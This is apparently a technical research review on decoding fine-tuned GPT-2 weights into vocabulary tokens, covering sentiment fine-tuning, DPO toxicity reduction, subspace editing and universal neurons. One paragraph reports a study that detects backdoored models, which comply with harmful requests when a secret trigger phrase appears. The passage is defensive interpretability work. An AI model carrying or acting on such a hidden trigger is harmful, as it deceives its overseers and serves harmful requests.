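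The second contrast is between words people use when they chat about films and words from subjects like payments and regulations, not really between positive and negative sentiment. The value subhead in the last row has "awesome" and "hilarious" at one end, along with swear words and "dont" without its apostrophe. A query subhead in layer 10 has "horrible", "comedy" and "mediocre" together, opposite "Payments" and "Coinbase". A classifier that is only given film reviews doesn't need to distinguish them from regulations, so it is odd that fine-tuning moved weights along this direction at all.

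The words of praise are odd too. "Pioneering" appears in ten of the 41 pairs of lists, always opposite words of criticism and usually alongside "complementary", "strengthens", "prosper" and the fragment "#knit". Few people would describe a film as "complementary", so these words look more like the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary furthest from those an angry reviewer would use than a sample of what happy reviewers write.

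### The classification head

The head has one weight vector for each label, and Dar and colleagues decoded both. The negative list is as clear as any in the paper. Besides insults, it includes "bland", "lame", "incompetence", "pointless", "useless", "mediocre", "sloppy" and "CGI" (computer-generated imagery, which reviewers often criticize). The positive list is much less clear. It includes "passions", "cherish", "loves", "honoured" and "friendships", but not "wonderful", "amazing" or "masterpiece". More than half of its 30 tokens lack a leading space, and most of those are fragments such as "#yssey" and "#etooth" (presumably from "Odyssey" and "Bluetooth").

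The positive and negative lists are probably a single piece of evidence. With two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other's by the same amount, so each training step moves the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. If Dar and colleagues decoded the changes in the head since the start of training, the lists are the two ends of one ranking. In that case, the positive list is unclear because it holds whatever tokens are furthest from the complaints, which also explains "pioneering".

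The head is a reading weight because the model multiplies its vectors with the final residual stream. Its readable lists therefore fit the pattern in the table of counts.

### What training adds to a neuron

Dar and colleagues remark that the two unreadable groups are "curiously" the ones the model adds to the residual stream. This is surprising because feed-forward values are normally the easiest weights to decode. They don't explain why it happens. The explanation below is an inference from how gradient descent works, and nobody seems to have tested it on these weights.

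Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a feed-forward neuron, let *x* be the vector the layer reads at some position, *k* and *v* the neuron's key and value, and *g* the error signal, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron has written to it. The neuron writes *f*(*x*·*k*)*v*, so by the chain rule

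> gradient for *v* = *f*(*x*·*k*) *g*
>
> gradient for *k* = (*g*·*v*) *f*′(*x*·*k*) *x*

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. In both lines, everything except the last factor is a single number. So each training example changes the value by a multiple of the error signal, and changes the key by a multiple of the layer's input. Over many steps, the key's difference vector becomes a weighted sum of the vectors that the layer received while GPT-2 was reading reviews, and the value's difference vector becomes a weighted sum of error signals. (This is exact for plain gradient descent without LayerNorm. Adam, the more usual training method, rescales each coordinate separately, so there it is only approximate.)

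The layer's inputs are hidden states, and the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2's hidden states in the upper layers. Projecting a key's difference vector is therefore close to applying the logit lens to a weighted sum of hidden states from many positions in the reviews, so it makes sense that the projection produces words about films.

Error signals come from the other end of the model. Let *w*₊ and *w*₋ be the head's vectors for the two labels, and let *p* be the probability the model gave to the correct label. LayerNorm aside, the error signal at the position the head reads is

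> *g* = −(1 − *p*)(*w*₊ − *w*₋) for a positive review
>
> *g* = (1 − *p*)(*w*₊ − *w*₋) for a negative one

Both are multiples of one direction, *w*₊ − *w*₋. The head is new, so this direction starts out random and unrelated to the embedding matrix. If a feed-forward value in the last layer moves along it, the change is therefore random relative to the token embeddings. Geva and colleagues' annotators found hardly any related meanings in the token lists decoded from random vectors, and Dar and colleagues found the same for the writing weights.

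Pretraining is different because the model has to predict a token through E. The error signal at the top of the stack is then

> *g* = (average of all token embeddings, weighted by predicted probability) − (embedding of the correct token)

and each step adds to a value vector some of the embedding of the token that actually came next. A neuron that tends to fire before months collects the embeddings of months. The same weights can thus be readable after pretraining while the changes from this fine-tuning are not.

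### Why there are two kinds of contrast

The gradient for the key also accounts for some odd features of the lists. Write *d* for *w*₊ − *w*₋. Substituting the error signal gives the change in a last-layer key in one step, with η for the step size:

> Δ*k* = η(*d*·*v*) [sum over positive reviews of (1 − *p*)*f*′*x* − sum over negative reviews of (1 − *p*)*f*′*x*]

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum of inputs from positive reviews minus a weighted sum of inputs from negative reviews. If the two sums have equal total weight, whatever all reviews have in common cancels, leaving only the difference between praise and criticism. Otherwise, some of what they have in common remains.

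Suppose the vocabulary consists of "good" (1, 0), "bad" (−1, 0), "film" (0, 1) and "tax" (0, −1). A typical positive review has the vector (1, 2) and a typical negative one (−1, 2), since both are mostly about films. With a weight of 0.3 for each, the change in the key is

> 0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.3 × (−1, 2) = (0.6, 0)

so "good" is at the top, "bad" at the bottom, and the other two score 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the change is (0.6, 0.8). Now "film" comes first with 0.8 and "tax" last with −0.8, although the labels never had anything to do with taxes. Uneven weights are easy to come by, because *f*′ is near zero for reviews on which the neuron is strongly negative, so a neuron that rarely responds to one kind of review learns mostly from the other kind. On this account, the paperwork in the lists is a by-product. It shows what GPT-2 was reading, and says little about what it learned to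 distinguish.

Praise is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom because the sign of *d*·*v* depends on whether the neuron's pretrained value points the same way as the new head's random direction. The two cases are about equally likely. Among the four layer 11 keys that Dar and colleagues sampled, praise or warmth is at the top of the difference for two and at the top of its negative for the other two.

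In the formula, neurons in the last layer differ only in the number *d*·*v* and in how *f*′ weights the reviews, so their keys should all move along much the same few directions. That would explain why "pioneering" and "#knit" recur. Twelve good keys out of twelve may therefore be closer to three or four independent observations than to twelve, and the one-in-a-trillion figure overstates the evidence for the same reason.

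Dar and colleagues used the Hugging Face library, where the standard version of the head takes its input from the stream only at the last token of the text. If they kept that design, the keys in layer 11, the last layer, received inputs from only one position in each review, usually a full stop. The embedding of a full stop has no sentiment, so words like "pointless" must come from information that earlier layers gathered at that position, perhaps a prediction of the next word or a general representation of the review. The token list doesn't show which.

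### The same argument for attention heads

For an attention head, write *x*_i for the stream at the current position *i*, *x*_j for the stream at an earlier position *j*, A_ij for the attention weight between them, and c_ij for the gradient of the loss with respect to their attention score. Up to constants, each position *i* then contributes the following gradients:

| Subhead | Gradient |
|---|---|
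| Output subhead | a number × *g*_i |
| Value subhead | a number × Σ_j A_ij*x*_j |
| Query subhead | a number × *x*_i |
| Key subhead | a number × Σ_j c_ij*x*_j |

During fine-tuning, the output subheads (W_O) accumulate error signals, as feed-forward values do, while the query, key and value subheads (W_Q, W_K and W_V) accumulate residual stream vectors, as feed-forward keys do. The same reasoning therefore predicts zeros for W_O and readable lists for the other three, which matches Dar and colleagues' counts.

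W_K may have done worst of the readable types, with 7 of 12, because the part of the stream common to all positions in a review cancels in a key subhead. The subhead's coefficients c_ij sum to zero over *j*, since adding the same amount to all of one position's attention scores leaves its attention unchanged. The result is a contrast between some tokens in the review and others. A value subhead instead averages the stream over the positions the head attends to, which preserves whatever those positions have in common.

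Several of the W_K lists contain words that could help a head find where a review gives its verdict, but that don't express sentiment the way "masterpiece" does. One list in layer 9 has sentence openers at one end ("Then", "Instead", "Unfortunately", "Secondly"), and another has "pretty", "very" and "much" opposite bits of punctuation. A list in layer 10 has "Thankfully", "Luckily" and "Perhaps" at one end and "work", "outdoors" and "together" at the other. It was generous to count these lists as evidence that the changes describe sentiment. The difference between 7 of 12 for W_K and 10 of 12 for W_Q is only three vectors, though, and could easily be due to chance.

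### Where the explanation could fail

The argument about writing weights depends on the head's direction staying close to random. The head starts out random, but it is itself a reading weight, so training adds review vectors to it. Once the learned part outweighs the random start, the error signal will point partly along a sentiment direction, and the feed-forward values should begin to change in readable ways. The values would then have moved at random for only part of training.

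How serious this is depends on what Dar and colleagues decoded for the head, which they call the "finetuning vector" of the classifier weight. If they decoded the weight's change from its random starting value, the clear negative list is what the derivation predicts, and the full weight could still be mostly random. If they decoded the finished weight, the learned part was already large enough to be readable despite the random start, and at least a few of the 24 writing vectors should have a theme. Something else must then have kept them unreadable.

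There are other candidates. The writing weights may hardly have moved, which would leave their differences full of noise from individual training batches. A token list wouldn't show this. In layers 9 and 10, the error signal also has to pass back through the layers above. On its way through a neuron, it changes according to

> *g*_before = *g*_after + (*g*_after·*v*) *f*′(*x*·*k*) *k*

so it picks up a multiple of the key of every active neuron it passes. Pretrained keys can be readable one at a time, but a sum of thousands of them, with weights that depend on a random direction, probably isn't. This would give unreadable writing weights in the lower two layers even if the head's direction were no longer random.

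All of this is easy to check for someone with the two sets of weights:

- In layer 11, the changes to the 3,072 feed-forward values should be nearly parallel to one another, apart from their sign. No other account obviously predicts this.
- They should also have a high cosine similarity with the head's *w*₊ − *w*₋, either at the start of training or on average over it.
- Comparing the average lengths of the changes to reading and writing weights would show whether the writing weights had moved at all.

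A more convincing test would repeat the fine-tuning without a new head. One could add a phrase such as "This film was" after each review and train GPT-2 to continue with "good" or "bad" through its original output table. The error signal would then consist of token embeddings from the first step. If the differences for feed-forward values and W_O became readable, that would mean the new head had caused the zeros. If they stayed unreadable, the explanation above would be wrong or incomplete. Finding "good" in the list would be trivial, since the experimenter chose it as a label. Other words of praise would be somewhat better evidence, though "great" would score high just because its embedding is similar to that of "good".

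### Decoding the gradients themselves

Work on gradients gives some reason to expect this test to succeed. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) extended the logit lens to the backward pass, the stage of training that computes the error signals. They prove that the gradient of a weight matrix is a low-rank combination of the layer's inputs on the forward pass and the error signals it receives on the backward pass. This is the derivation above in matrix form, with one term for each position in the text.

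They studied how GPT-2 and Llama 2 change when learning a new fact from a prompt and a target word. They describe the update as "imprint and shift", because the feed-forward keys take on an imprint of the layer's input and the feed-forward values shift the layer's output towards the target. Both parts of the update can be decoded into tokens because, in their setting, the error signal comes from predicting a word through the model's own output table. They also used this idea to edit facts in GPT-2 by adding the target word's embedding to the feed-forward values instead of computing a backward pass.

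So when the training target is a word, changes to writing weights can decode to that word. The new head is therefore the most likely reason for Dar and colleagues' zeros. However, Katz and colleagues studied updates for single facts, and thousands of training steps on long reviews could have different effects.

### How much the lists show about the fine-tuned model

This is probably the best evidence in Dar and colleagues' paper that projection can recover something real about training. The theme was predictable, the vectors came from a random sample, and the judges reported their failures. But the sample was small and came from one task and one model. A vector could count as good because of either end, so a lenient judge had two chances per vector, and no one without knowledge of the task checked the judgements. Researchers could address most of these problems by giving the 72 pairs of lists,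 along with lists from a model fine-tuned on, say, legal documents, to readers who don't know which weights the lists come from.

Training a copy of the model on the same reviews with shuffled labels would also help. This copy couldn't learn what separates good reviews from bad ones, but its reading weights would still accumulate review vectors. If the derivation is right, the contrast between film talk and paperwork should largely remain, while the contrast between praise and criticism should mostly disappear. Only the contrast between praise and criticism would then be evidence of what the original model had learned about sentiment, and seven of the twelve lists for feed-forward keys might not meet that standard.

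Even a list that passed would describe a change in what a neuron responds to, and that neuron may have little effect on the label. Dar and colleagues did not undo individual changes to see whether the classifier got worse. They did reuse the three fine-tuned layers on top of a larger GPT-2, but that tests whether the layers fit another model, not whether the lists describe them correctly. *Latent Space Collapse*, a LessWrong post about another GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB, comes closer to undoing individual changes by replacing whole fine-tuned layers with the original ones. Testing a token list would require restoring the old values of, for example, just the keys whose differences decode to criticism, and comparing how much the classifier worsens with what happens when the same number of other keys are restored.

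## Toxicity training and later tests of reading fine-tuned weights

The sentiment fine-tuning taught GPT-2 to label text through a new output layer. Developers more often fine-tune a language model to change what it writes, in which case the training signal reaches the weights through the embedding matrix. If the new output layer caused the unreadable changes in the writing weights, the changes from this kind of training should be easier to decode. Several groups have studied one example, training GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text.

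### Training on pairs of continuations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. Let π be the probability the model currently gives a continuation, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss for one pair is

> −log sigmoid(β log[π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)] − β log[π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋)])

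where the sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, making the preferred continuation twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely lowers it to 0.626.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to all the weights of GPT-2 medium. For each prompt, a sentence from Wikipedia, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while a classifier steered it towards toxic text. They generated 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

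### Finding toxic neurons

To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a single vector that separates toxic from harmless comments. The probe used the final layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and was right 94% of the time. They then ranked GPT-2 medium's 98,304 feed-forward value vectors by cosine similarity with the probe, kept the top 128, and projected some of them onto the vocabulary.

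The closest match was neuron 770 in layer 19, whose list consists of swear words, "garbage" and "trash". Other lists contain different kinds of insult, such as "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense" for a neuron in layer 12 and "disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable" for one in layer 16.

The probe decodes to swear words, so values that resemble it should decode to similar words. The lists are therefore weaker evidence than if someone had found the neurons another way. The differences between the lists are more informative, because the probe doesn't distinguish contempt from obscenity.

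Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the final stream lowered toxicity to 0.305 and raised perplexity about as much as DPO did. Like Geva and colleagues' experiment with polite neurons, this mostly confirms what the vector does when added to the stream or removed from it, but doesn't show that DPO works through the neuron. Lee and colleagues also used the probe to steer GPT-2 when generating the toxic continuations, so the training data may have been unusually closely tied to the neurons they were studying.

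### The same lists after training

The toxic values hardly changed during training. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001 for all weights except the output table. Because projection is linear, such small changes leave a neuron's token list practically the same.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO had lowered the toxic neurons' activations by shifting the residual stream in a consistent direction, so that it matched the neurons' keys less well. The keys, like the values, had barely changed. Someone who decoded neuron 770 before and after training would see the same words in both its key list and its value list, although the model now wrote much less text of that kind. A value list shows what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, and training can change how often it fires without changing the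 neuron. Lee and colleagues add that this kind of training is fairly easy to undo, since the toxic neurons are still there.

The shift in the stream came from small changes to many feed-forward values in earlier layers. Most of these values had moved in the opposite direction to the stream, which surprised Lee and colleagues. They explain this by the function *f*, which gives most of GPT-2's neurons a slightly negative activation, reversing what their values contribute. For example, if 4,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05 and their values each move by −0.01 along some direction, together they shift the stream by +2 along that direction.

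The gradient for feed-forward values, which also accounted for the sentiment results, predicts this reversal. With *g* for the error signal and *f* for the neuron's activation, one step of gradient descent changes the value by −η*fg*. If the activation stays the same, the neuron's output changes by

> *f* × (−η*fg*) = −η*f*²*g*

Since *f*² can't be negative, every neuron's output moves in the direction that lowers the loss. But if *f* is negative, the value itself has to move the other way.

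In the upper layers, training should move the value of a neuron with a negative activation towards the words that the training discourages. The top words decoded from the neuron's difference vector could then be full of swear words, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the neuron had learned to promote them. To interpret the list correctly, the reader would need to know the sign of the neuron's usual activation, which the weights alone don't give.

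Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Their training settings probably contributed too. Their optimiser, RMSprop, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and they used a learning rate of one millionth. Over about 1,500 steps, a weight would move by only about 0.0015 even if every step pushed it in the same direction.

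### How many neurons account for the fall

Lee later co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which revises the first paper. The team trained GPT-2 medium with a learning rate ten times higher and found that values still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. They then asked how much of the fall in toxicity came from the toxic neurons' lower activations.

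In the original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to those neurons' averages after DPO. One selection was the 256 neurons whose values were closest to a toxicity probe. Another was the 59 of these for which GPT-4o judged at least one of the top ten tokens to be a toxic word. The remaining selections came from the 57,501 neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO.

| Neurons with post-DPO activations | Number | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
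|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.545 | 0% |
| Toxic word in the top ten tokens | 59 | 0.479 | 19.7% |
| Closest to the probe | 256 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Toxic value, positive activation | about 4,000 | 0.407 | 41% |
| The same, plus anti-toxic value, negative activation | about 33,000 | 0.216 | 98% |
| All whose contribution fell | 57,501 | 0.139 | 121% |
| DPO itself | – | 0.210 | 100% |

An "anti-toxic" value points away from the probe, so a negative activation makes it push slightly towards toxic words. Suppose such a value adds −2 to a swear word's score at an activation of 1. At an activation of −0.1, it adds 0.2. If DPO moves the activation to −0.08, the value adds only 0.16. This change is tiny for one neuron, but it can add up across the tens of thousands of such neurons in GPT-2 medium.

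The last two selections can't show that DPO needed all those neurons, because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons after seeing which ones had changed in a way that lowers toxicity. Matching or beating DPO is also less impressive because the selections leave out the 41% of neurons that changed in a way that raises toxicity. Giving only those neurons their post-DPO activations raised toxicity to 0.853. The result for the toxic neurons is more reliable, and it contradicts the idea that DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few of them.

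These results only partly support using token lists to find the neurons behind DPO's effect. The 59 neurons with toxic words in their lists account for over four-fifths of the effect of the 256 neurons, so the lists picked out the more important ones. But about 80% of DPO's effect came from elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, only 7, 3 and 14 neurons, respectively, had toxic words in their top ten tokens, and they accounted for less than 2% of the effect in each model.

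Short lists also miss the anti-toxic neurons, because the relevant words are at the bottom of the ranking. Reversing the sign of neuron 1307 in layer 11 gives a list with "darn", "kidding" and "freaking".

The full set of token scores is more useful than the short lists of top tokens. Yang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five swear words, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the result to sort neurons into toxic and anti-toxic. They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by only 1%, in the direction expected to lower toxicity. GPT-2 medium's toxicity score fell to 0.238, close to DPO's 0.210, although its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well. The sorting used only each value's scores for ten tokens, so the scores contain useful information even about neurons whose top tokens don't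 look toxic.

### Removing a toxic subspace

Even if toxicity is spread across thousands of neurons, it could lie along a few directions that they share. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), Uppaal, He and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 medium and removed them from its weights without any training.

They ran the model on 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences and took the difference between the hidden states in each pair. They removed the average direction of the harmless sentences from these differences, then used singular value decomposition to find the strongest remaining directions. In layer 14, the first two directions decode mostly to swear words and words such as "stupid", "really" and "kinda". The third decodes to words such as "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth to words such as "nation", "globalization" and "continent".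 The average direction that was removed decodes to commas, "and", "the" and "in".

They kept the first two directions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and edited each feed-forward value in layer 11 and above:

> *v*_edited = *v* − (*v*·*a*₁)*a*₁ − (*v*·*a*₂)*a*₂

The edited neurons can no longer write along either direction. This edit removes the toxic part of what the neurons write, whereas DPO changes how strongly the toxic neurons fire and leaves their token lists unchanged.

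The method lowered toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 on a scale of 100 and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO lowered toxicity to about 36. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average direction, toxicity fell to 9.9, but perplexity reached 94.9 and the text became nonsense. A plausible reason is that this direction decodes to common words such as "and" and "the", which the model needs to form sentences.

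DPO compares better with editing when the other two studies are included. Uppaal and colleagues gave DPO 2,000 pairs, and it cut toxicity by about a quarter, compared with 44% for the edit. In the other two studies, which used more pairs, DPO cut toxicity by 54% and 61%. The studies differ in their settings, and Lee and colleagues also used a different toxicity classifier, so one can't rank the methods precisely. The edit does need less data, and mislabelled pairs barely affect it, because swapping the two sentences of a pair only reverses the sign of their difference, which doesn't change the singular directions.

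These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' count, because the edit alters over 50,000 neurons. Toxicity can be concentrated in a few directions even if no small group of neurons is responsible for it. This is a reason to recombine weights before reading them. However, describing toxicity with two directions is probably a simplification. Yang and colleagues decomposed 128 toxic values into three main directions and found that about three-quarters of all values were toxic along at least one and anti-toxic along another.

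### Comparison with the sentiment result

Dar and colleagues found readable changes in most of the sentiment model's reading weights, while a reader of the toxicity model's value lists would notice almost no change. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-2 base | GPT-2 medium |
| Training goal | the right label from a new head | preferred text over rejected text |
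| Trained layers | top three | all |
| What the researchers decoded | differences between old and new weights | whole value vectors |

The last row is enough to explain the contrast, because a small change to a vector can't show up in the list of tokens decoded from the whole vector. The list decoded from a difference vector doesn't depend on the vector's size, so a change of one part in a thousand shows up as clearly as a change of one half. Decoding differences might have revealed DPO's changes, though anyone reading the lists would have to allow for the reversed signs.

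Uppaal and colleagues provide some evidence on what those lists would contain. For a simplified model with a single weight matrix, they show that the gradient at the first step of DPO is proportional to

> −sum over pairs of (*e*₊*x*₊ᵀ − *e*₋*x*₋ᵀ)

where *e*₊ and *e*₋ are the output embeddings of the next tokens in the preferred and rejected text, and *x*₊ and *x*₋ are the hidden states before them. The writing side of the update therefore consists of token embeddings. In GPT-2 medium itself, the first-step gradients for feed-forward values overlapped with the toxic subspace far more than a random matrix did, and the overlap was greatest in later layers.

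This pattern would be expected if the new head caused the zeros for writing weights in the sentiment model. But the measurement covers only the first step and whole matrices, so it doesn't show that the final change to any single neuron would be readable.

### Reading differences in newer models

Researchers still use projection onto the vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six types of method for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Two studies from 2025 tried to infer from a newer model's internals what it had been fine-tuned to do, but neither decodes weights into tokens the way Dar and colleagues did.

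In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) decode activations. They ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, took the difference between the two versions' hidden states at the middle layer, and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens. They converted each average into tokens with the logit lens and with a stronger method called Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and records the word it outputs.

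They tested 33 fine-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. At the best of the five positions, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The cat model's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model judged relevance after being given the training goal, which may have inflated the percentages.

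In a harder test, a GPT-5 agent that didn't know the goal received the decoded tokens and samples of text generated while adding the difference to the model. After giving the models five prompts, it identified the broad goal for 91% of them. An agent without the decoded material did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues' method works where reading single weights might fail, because an activation difference adds up the effects of all the weight changes in the layers below. DPO's changes in GPT-2 also consistently shifted the residual stream, even though each weight barely moved. The method requires running both models, but almost any text will do.

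The tokens often reveal the subject of the training data but not what the model learned to do with it. For a model trained on reckless financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which would fit good advice as well. Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting to whatever all the training examples have in common. The film talk in the sentiment lists probably has a similar origin. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as training text, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad goal. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

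In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, decompose the differences for the attention output and feed-forward output matrices, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. These are the writing weights, whose changes Dar and colleagues couldn't read. But Zhong and Raghunathan interpret each direction through the texts whose activations align with it most, so their results don't test whether the directions can be read as token lists.

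The directions do contain information about the training. Zhong and Raghunathan tested them on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase is present. They flagged any text whose activations fell outside the range seen in normal conversations. In eight of nine set-ups, this method caught at least 93% of the completions that followed the secret phrase, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it caught 67%, and their headline range of 93–100% omits this result. They attribute the lower figure to trigger words that were common in the normal conversations. For models trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of completions on that topic.

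Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three publicly released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the conversations at the two extremes. Emojis appeared in the summaries of 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. When they gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The directions correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but did not reveal that OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama.

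Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare the directions' summaries with the data. Political content made up about 2–4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but no summary mentioned politics. They suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much. That is possible, but a summary can also describe only what appears in the conversations run through the model, so a topic missing from those conversations would be missing from the summaries too. Between 47% and 67% of the directions in each model got a summary containing the word "multilingual", which is too vague to show much about what any one direction does.

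## How far the readings carry over to other sizes, training runs and architectures

Most of the token lists that Dar and colleagues printed come from a single set of weights, OpenAI's GPT-2 medium. What they show might also hold for a smaller or larger GPT-2, a copy trained from a different random start, another model that takes over GPT-2 medium's hidden states, or a model with a different architecture. Each case needs its own evidence, since two training runs could both produce a neuron for months even if the same procedure gave only noise on Llama.

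### Base, medium and large

Dar and colleagues also printed some lists for GPT-2 base and large, and a few themes seem to recur.

| Theme | Base | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Layer 9, head 7: her, herself; their, themselves; she, Louise | Layer 18, head 1: women, Marie; Mrs, Anne | Layer 27, head 12: she, Marie; hers, Gloria |
| Prepositions | none printed | Layer 20, head 9: during, periods; on, behalf; LIKE, lihood | Layer 27, head 6: from, afar; on, behalf; like, lihood |
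| Places | Layer 11, head 2: Saudi, Arabia; Finnish, onen; Icelandic, sson | Layer 16, heads 2 and 6, and layer 21, head 12: Winnipeg, Edmonton; India, Mumbai; Turkish, oglu | Layer 23, head 5: Queensland, Brisbane; Canada, Trudeau |

The gender heads differ more than their shared label suggests. Most of the base head's pairs join a pronoun to its reflexive form, such as "his, himself" and "Its, itself", and only some of the remaining pairs include women's names. The medium head pairs nouns for women with first names, and the large head pairs feminine pronouns with first names. The medium and large heads might have much the same function, but the base head seems to have a different one.

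The medium and large preposition heads are more similar and share some pairs. The large head's list also contains "with, stood", "by, products" and "or, acle", so the head seems to complete phrases as well as words that begin with a short function word. The list for head 11 in layer 10 of GPT-2 base is in the same group, but its pairs are related nouns, such as "tales, stories" and "hurdles, obstacles".

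Among the heads for places, similarity between sizes depends as much on the relation as on the topic. The head in base links nationalities to typical surname endings, as does head 12 in layer 21 of medium. The head in large mostly covers Canada and Australia, which also take up much of the list for head 2 in layer 16 of medium. Head 6 in the same layer of medium mainly covers Indian cities and states, and none of the heads printed for the other sizes corresponds to it.

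The similar heads also sit at similar relative depths. All three gender heads have exactly three-quarters of their model's layers below them. The two surname heads have 92% and 88% below them, and the two Canadian and Australian heads have 67% and 64%. This would make sense if the three model sizes carried out the same steps in the same order, but such matches are easy to find after seeing the lists, especially when nearly all the listed heads come from upper layers.

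The place head in GPT-2 large also gives some evidence about whether the place heads in GPT-2 medium copy. Its list still includes pairs of identical tokens, such as "Canberra, Canberra", "Winnipeg, Winnipeg" and "RCMP, RCMP", and the medium lists may well have had such pairs before Dar and colleagues filtered them.

The query-key lists contain one more possible match between medium and large. In medium, head 12 in layer 19 pairs years with words from headings and notices. In large, head 7 in layer 19 has pairs such as "2015, Released", "tonight, Friday" and "Copyright, Contents", which also look like the text around a web article. Another head in large, in layer 20, is hard to summarise, with pairs such as "outdoor, outdoors", "Corn, burg" and "retali, against".

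Dar and colleagues fairly call the base and large examples a "proof of concept", since they chose the examples and give no rate of readable heads for any size. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, so someone looking for one about women has many chances to find it. Unlike the lists for large, the three for base include only tokens found in film reviews. In GPT-2 large, the transpose preserved dot products less well than the pseudo-inverse did, so the case for using it to read weights is weaker there.

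### Neurons that recur from one training run to another

Comparing models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, is a more systematic test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used five copies of GPT-2 base and five of medium that a group at Stanford had trained from different seeds. The researchers ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that fire on the same text. They gave each neuron in one model this score:

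> excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons)

The random mixtures come from multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers. They show how close the best match would be if single neurons had no special status. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

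About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) met this standard for universality, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 base and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Model size can't fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 base, though larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons.

The researchers say there is no principled threshold, and the choice matters a great deal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 base at three points during training, using 5 million tokens. They compared pairs of models instead of averaging over all the others.

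| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons appear in the first quarter of training, and over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. In the last two layers, that share is more than 90%.

Given these numbers, most readings of GPT-2 medium's neurons are unlikely to carry over to other models. Neuron 400 in layer 21 is about months in OpenAI's weights, but there is no reason to expect the same of the neuron with that number in another run. Only about one neuron in 80 has a close match anywhere in the other models. The original study concludes that single neurons are not the right unit for analysing most of what a network does, which agrees with the view that one should recombine weights before reading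 them.

However, a neuron can fail this test even if every run learns the same concept. Suppose one model has a single neuron that activates on month names, and another model divides the months evenly among five neurons. Because month names are rare in text, each of the five would have a correlation of about √(1/5), or 0.45, with the single neuron. All five would fall below the threshold, although both models detect months equally well.

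### What the recurring neurons promote

Universal neurons tend to have higher vocabulary kurtosis than other neurons in the same layer, so their value vectors single out a few tokens more sharply. In the later layers, almost all of them belong to one of three families:

- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens and leave most others about the same. One raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
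- Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for instance tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

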